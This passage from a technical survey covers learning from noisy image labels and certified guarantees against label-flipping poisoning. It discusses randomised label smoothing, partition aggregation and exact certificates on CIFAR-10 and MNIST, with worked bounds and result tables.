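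| Label noise | Accuracy with all labels | After removal | With only the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 40% | 56.7% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Symmetric, 80% | 16.6% | 54.4% | 87.4% |
| Pair flipping, 20% | 76.3% | 89.7% | 90.8% |
| Pair flipping, 40% | 56.3% | 58.7% | 89.2% |

The method nearly fails under pair flipping at 40%. Pleiss and colleagues explain that the network learns to predict the wrong labels often, so these labels have larger margins than the fake class. Under this noise, the ideal predictor described earlier, which matches the label frequencies, gives a wrong label a logit margin of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, and a fake label a margin of about −1.79, so most wrong labels pass the test. Under symmetric noise at 40%, wrong labels have a margin of −2.60 and fail it.

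At a pair-flipping rate of 20%, the two margins are −1.39 and −2.08, so the ideal predictor would not separate them correctly either. The method probably succeeded because it uses the 99th percentile of the fake class, which is well above the typical value. The ranking may still be useful at 40%, since correct labels have a margin of +0.41. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that another way of choosing the threshold might work better for this kind of noise.

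### Enlarging only the margins that are already large

Shi and colleagues combine a margin loss with a test of this kind. They define the margin as the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class, so it lies between −1 and 1. For each batch, they choose a threshold so that a set share of the images, usually 10 to 20%, have margins below it. They then add a loss term that enlarges margins and gives less weight to images below the threshold.

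The weight rises gradually with the margin. Suppose the threshold is −0.2. A correctly labelled image with a margin of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.73, while a mislabelled one with a margin of −0.8 gets 0.35. Because the weight itself depends on the margin, the push on the first image strengthens further, to 0.89, and the push on the second weakens to 0.17. The ordinary classification loss still applies in full to both images, so the method gives wrong labels less margin but does not stop the network from fitting them.

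With 20% of the labels wrong, the extra term improved accuracy in all twelve combinations of four losses and three data sets, by 1.58 points on average and 3.39 at most. When the threshold was set so that 15% of the CIFAR-100 images fell below it, over 78% of those images were mislabelled, and they made up nearly three fifths of all the mislabelled images.

They also added the margin term to Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues' linear classifier on pretrained features. On the crowdsourced CIFAR-10 labels with a 40% error rate, this raised accuracy from 95.7% to 97.2%. Most of that accuracy comes from the pretrained features.

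Like Zhen and colleagues' radius term under the MACER condition, this term can strengthen an early mistake.

### Margin size, limited fitting or choice of labels?

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) compared a range of networks and found no correlation between resistance to attacks and resistance to memorising noisy labels. Some robust networks did badly after training on wrong labels, while some vulnerable ones did well. This makes margin size an unlikely general explanation for tolerance of wrong labels, because if large margins were the main protection, robust networks should generally resist memorisation. However, the networks differed in many ways, so a particular margin method could still help.

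Limited fitting explains more of the results, as long as the limit applies mainly to wrong labels. Cao and colleagues trained networks on part of WebVision, a collection of web images with many wrong labels. Their varied penalty raised validation accuracy from 59.4% to 69.2%, while accuracy on the training labels hardly changed, from 69.0% to 69.1%, so the network may have fitted more of the right labels and fewer of the wrong ones. Strengthening a uniform penalty lowered training accuracy to 63.4%, and validation accuracy never exceeded 65.8%.

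Label smoothing also limits fitting by capping the logit margin. With ten classes and a target probability of 0.9 for the given label, the loss is lowest at a logit margin of ln 81, or about 4.4, and rises beyond it. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) proposes an adaptive form for noisy labels and argues that it also makes a network smoother. The proof assumes that training images lie ever closer together, which is unrealistic for photographs. The input margin grows only if the steepness falls by a larger factor than the logit margin does.

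Choosing which labels to trust has the clearest support. Pleiss and colleagues' final network has no margin term, yet under 40% symmetric noise it comes within three points of a network trained only on correct labels. Networks can therefore tolerate wrong labels of this kind without enlarged margins. However, Pleiss and colleagues' method nearly fails under 40% pair flipping. Wrong labels are even harder to recognise at 45%, so Zhen and colleagues' 80.8% at that rate is harder to explain by selection alone.

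## Can a prediction be guaranteed against wrong training labels?

Yes, a label-flip certificate guarantees that one prediction would stay the same if up to a stated number of training labels were different. On data as varied as CIFAR-10, the known guarantees cover changes to at most about 2% of the labels. Certified training, adversarial training and margin losses give no such guarantee.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues introduced such certificates for individual predictions in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). Their method also uses randomised smoothing, but it randomises the training labels instead of the pixels of the test image.

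### Smoothing over the training labels

With two classes and one test image, the idea is as follows:

1. Flip each training label independently with probability q.
2. Train a classifier on the resulting labels and record its prediction for the test image.
3. Repeat with fresh flips, and return the class that wins the most votes.

The relevant margin is the winner's lead in the vote, not an input or logit margin. If the winner's share of the votes, p, is close to 1, changing a few of the original labels cannot overturn the result.

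To find out how many labels that is, suppose two versions of the training labels differ on r images. Random flipping turns each version into a probability distribution over sets of labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The bound then takes three steps:

1. Take an image with label 1 in one version and 0 in the other. After flipping, its label is 1 with probability 1 − q in the first case and q in the second. The divergence is (1 − q) log((1 − q)/q) + q log(q/(1 − q)), which simplifies to (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q).
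2. The flips are independent, so the divergences add up. Images with the same label in both versions contribute nothing, and the total is r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q).
3. To change the prediction, the winner's share must fall from p to 1/2. The divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability p is −½ log(4p(1 − p)). The votes depend only on the labels, so they cannot differ more than the labels do. The total in step 2 must therefore reach this value before the winner can lose its majority.

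The prediction is thus safe as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, this is −3.23 divided by −0.68, or 4.8, so the certificate covers 4 flips. With q = 0.1 and the same p, the result is 0.92, so it covers none. The table gives the number of flips covered for other values:

| Vote share p | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
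| 0.99 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 8 | 34 |

A larger q covers more flips for a given vote share but corrupts more of the training data, which usually lowers the vote share. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a tighter bound that covers about twice as many flips for the same p but takes longer to compute.

### Voting without retraining

Training a deep network for every vote would be far too slow. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead train only a linear classifier, by least squares, on fixed features. For CIFAR-10 they take the features from SimCLR, a method that learns from images without labels. The certificate assumes that flipping a label does not change the features, which would not be true of features learned from the same labels.

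Least squares chooses weights that bring the output close to 0 for images of one class and 1 for images of the other. For a new image, the output is

α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

where each y is a training label and the α values depend only on the features. The classifier predicts class 1 if this sum is at least 1/2. Flipping labels does not change the α values, so "retraining" only means adding up a different list of numbers.

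Sampling is also unnecessary. The losing class gets a vote when a set of flips pushes the sum across 1/2, and the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, limits the probability of this. The certificate therefore has no statistical error, unlike one from the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues.

Suppose that 100 training images have the same features as the test image, that all of them have label 1, and that no other image affects the prediction. Each α is then 0.01, and the vote goes wrong only when at least half of the 100 labels flip. The Chernoff bound on that probability is (4q(1 − q))⁵⁰, which gives these certificates:

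| q | Flips covered |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 19 |

A tiny q can work well because it brings p extremely close to 1. In this example, the prediction would actually stay the same after 49 label flips, so the certificates are quite loose.

On CIFAR-10, a guarantee against 175 label flips at q = 0.012 requires the losing votes' share to be below 10⁻⁹⁹⁰, which no feasible number of sampled votes could establish. Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a high-precision arithmetic library to represent such numbers.

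### Why regularisation helps

If the features hardly vary in some direction, ordinary least squares can give a few training labels very large α values. Ridge regularisation keeps these values down.

Suppose a prediction is a weighted sum of eleven labels, all equal to 1. If each label has a weight α of 1/11, six must be flipped to bring the sum below 1/2. When each label is flipped with probability q = 0.1, this happens in only 0.03% of the votes, and the certificate covers one flip. If one label has an α of 0.6 and the other ten have 0.04 each, flipping that one label is enough. At least 10% of the votes are then wrong, and the certificate doesn't cover any flips.

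Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a classifier without regularisation could tell the MNIST digits 1 and 7 apart with almost 100% accuracy. Regularisation lowered its accuracy slightly but let it certify many more predictions at nearly every number of flipped labels. Regularisation made little difference in their experiments with more than two classes.

### How many flips have been covered?

Certified accuracy at r flips is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certificate covering at least r flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier one test image at a time on Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. For more than 99% of the test images, 23 or fewer flips were enough to cause an error. Their smoothed classifier with q = 0.0001 had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips (1.3% of the training labels).

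The MNIST task with the digits 1 and 7 has 13,007 training images. The table compares certified accuracy with the accuracy of an ordinary classifier under attack, which is only an upper limit because a better attack could lower it further:

| Flips | Ordinary classifier under attack | q = 0.3 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.6% | 89.2% | 82.5% | 71.2% |
| 500 | 46.7% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 68.7% |
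| 1,000 | 15.0% | 57.3% | 62.8% | 66.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% | 40.9% | 50.7% | 63.8% |

A high q is worthwhile only when many labels are flipped. The figures in the bottom rows are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would be right about half the time whatever the training labels.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 71.8% against one flipped label, 62.3% against 100 and 50% against 175, which is 0.35% of the 50,000 labels. The paper's text gives q as 0.12 for this result, but its detailed figures fit 0.012.

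### Chosen flips and random errors

A label-flip certificate must hold for the worst possible set of flips. The attacker may know the training data, the algorithm and the test image, and may choose different flips for each test image. The 22,500 wrong labels in Zhen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment were random errors, which are not aimed at any prediction. Their network is therefore not necessarily more robust than one certified against 175 flips, even though 22,500 is about 130 times as many.

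In the group of 100 similar images, an attacker can reverse the majority by flipping 51 labels, or 0.1% of a training set of 50,000. If 10% of the labels in that training set are wrong at random, about 10 of the 5,000 errors fall in the group, and the chance that at least 50 do is less than 10⁻²². A classifier can therefore be accurate after thousands of random errors and still be vulnerable to a few dozen chosen by an attacker.

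Paleka and Sanyal found that label flips chosen by an attacker do little more harm than random ones. This does not contradict the point above, because their result concerns classifiers that fit every training label and an attacker who can also alter the test images, whereas a label-flip certificate concerns a fixed test image.

Systematic errors can resemble an attack even when nobody intends one. If annotators consistently give the same wrong label to one unusual kind of airplane, a few errors may reverse the majority for that kind. A certificate also covers these errors if there are few enough of them.

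### The guarantee starts from the labels actually given

The certificate guarantees that the method would make the same prediction if up to r of the labels it received were changed. Suppose m of those labels are already wrong. If m is at most r, correcting them is one of the changes covered, so training on the correct labels would give the same prediction. If m is larger than r, the certificate does not guarantee this.

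A certificate for 175 label flips covers existing errors only if the whole training set contains at most 175. The majority vote of three annotators on CIFAR-10 still left about 4,500 wrong labels. Even with 175 or fewer errors, the prediction may be wrong, because a classifier trained on correct labels also makes mistakes.

Existing errors also tend to shrink the certificate. If all 100 similar images are labelled "airplane", it takes 51 flips to put "automobile" ahead. If pair flipping at 45% has already left 55 airplane and 45 automobile labels, it takes only six more. Symmetric noise at 40% leaves about 60 correct labels and four or five for each other class, so it would take about 28 more flips.

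Randomising the labels does not correct them. With two classes and 45% of the labels wrong, flipping every label with probability 0.1 raises the expected share of wrong labels in the training data for each vote to 46%. If a smoothed classifier does well on noisy labels, the more likely causes are features learned without those labels, or regularisation.

### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained larger certificates by splitting the training set into k parts that share no images. They trained a separate classifier on each part and let the k classifiers vote. One flipped label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so the certificate is half the gap, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. If 700 classifiers vote for "airplane" and 200 for "automobile",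 the certificate covers 250 flips.

The proof requires that a changed label cannot affect the other classifiers in any way. Levine and Feizi therefore assign images to parts by their pixel values, and they fix the random seeds used in training. In the version for label flips, all the classifiers share features learned from the whole set of images without labels. This is essential on CIFAR-10, where each of 1,000 classifiers has only 50 labels to learn from:

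| Parts | Accuracy of a single classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Flips covered for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With 1,000 parts, the vote covers 392 flips, more than twice as many as the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, and is much more accurate. But 392 flips are only 0.8% of the labels, and a vote among k classifiers can never cover more than k/2 flips.

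Heavy random noise could leave such a vote accurate while greatly reducing its certificates. Each of the 1,000 parts has about five airplanes. If each classifier predicts the majority label among its five, about 59% would still predict "airplane" under pair flipping at 45%, and the vote would be correct by roughly 593 to 407. The certificate would cover 93 flips, compared with 500 for a unanimous vote. The prediction would be right despite 22,500 wrong labels, but the certificate would cover too few flips to guarantee the same prediction if those labels were corrected.

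Certificates can be far larger on an easy task. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, a specialised form of Levine and Feizi's method was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction had a certificate covering 5,952 label flips. That is nearly 46% of the 13,007 labels, close to the theoretical limit of one half. This is plausible only if the features separate the two classes almost perfectly before the classifier sees any labels, so that nearly every label supports the same answer. CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, is evidently a much harder task.

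*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each training example in several classifiers. There may be little room for improvement in general. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the individual classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. A constant factor could still make a large difference in practice.

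### Exact certificates

All these certificates are lower bounds, so a small one can mean either that the prediction is fragile or that the proof is loose. An exact certificate gives the true number of label flips that a prediction can withstand. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) derived the first exact certificates for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*.

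Sabanayagam and colleagues rely on a known result about infinitely wide networks. Trained with a suitable loss, such a network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier that compares a new input with the training examples. The comparison uses the network's neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity that reflects how much a small change to the weights that alters the output for one input also alters the output for another. They write the attack and the retraining as a single optimisation problem and solve it exactly. The running time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so the method handles only a few hundred labels.

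The tests used graphs, where the task is to classify nodes by their features and links. In one graph with two classes and 20 training labels, flipping a single label changed 5% of them. Certified accuracy against one flipped label ranged from 22.7% for a network that ignored the links to about 79% for the best graph network.

With four flips, the method could not certify any prediction individually. Individual certificates assume that the attacker can choose different flips for each test node, but in practice a network is usually trained once and then classifies every node. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also computed how many predictions can survive any single set of flips. For the graph networks they compared, more than 40% of test predictions survived four flips. Individual certificates look weak partly because they make a very pessimistic assumption about the attacker.

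*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made exact certificates fast enough for CIFAR-10. It proved that, with strong enough regularisation, the support vector machine gives every training image the same weight whatever its label. With labels of +1 and −1, the prediction is then the sign of a sum to which each training image contributes its label times its similarity to the test image. The worst attack flips the labels that contribute most to this sum.

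For example, suppose four images with label +1 have similarities of 4, 3, 3 and 2 to the test image, and two with label −1 have similarities of 1 each. The sum is 12 − 2 = 10. Flipping the first label lowers it to 2, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −4, which changes the prediction. No single flip can change it, so the exact certificate covers one flip.

On CIFAR-10, a single infinitely wide network of this kind, trained on SimCLR features, had useful certified accuracy up to about 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. The certificates are exact for this network, so a better proof could not extend them. For a real network they are only approximate, though its predictions approach those of the infinitely wide one as it gets wider.

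Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tightened the certificates for partition aggregation, which are usually calculated as if one flipped label could change any classifier's vote. Suppose 8 of 10 classifiers vote "airplane" and 2 vote "automobile", with ties going to "airplane". Four votes must change to alter the prediction, so the usual certificate covers three flips. If changing any one vote takes at least 50 flips, the tighter certificate covers 199.

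This can make a few large parts better than many small ones. With one type of strongly regularised network on CIFAR-10, the median certificate covered 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it covered 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. With weak regularisation, adding more parts helped at first. In several comparisons, a single network trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than any vote among networks of the same kind.

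The median of 219 flips is lower than Levine and Feizi's 392, but the two papers used different classifiers and defined the median differently. Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only correctly classified images, while Levine and Feizi count the whole test set. The newer result still shows that splitting the data into many parts can waste robustness that the individual networks already have.

### When does added label noise help?

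Bagging, an alternative to fixed parts, trains each classifier on a small random sample of the data, so most samples contain few or no corrupted examples. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) combined bagging with random changes to both images and labels. Their attacker could change an example's label and alter its image by a limited Euclidean distance. In the comparison with plain bagging, each label kept its true value with probability 0.9.

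Adding noise to both images and labels improved on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks (the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and a pair of CIFAR-10 classes), not on the full ten-class versions of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Rose and Oprea's explanation is that an image keeps much of its information after noise changes its pixels, whereas the label is the only indication of what the classifier should learn. With heavy noise on both, their certificates for the two MNIST digits covered attacks on up to 3.5% of the training set, or about 455 examples.

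This fits the earlier results of Rosenfeld and colleagues, who found that high values of q helped against many flips on the same two digits, but got larger certificates on CIFAR-10 with q = 0.012 than with q = 0.1. Random label changes can support a proof if the classifier can still learn the task despite them. On harder tasks, they can reduce the vote share by an amount that outweighs the protection they add.
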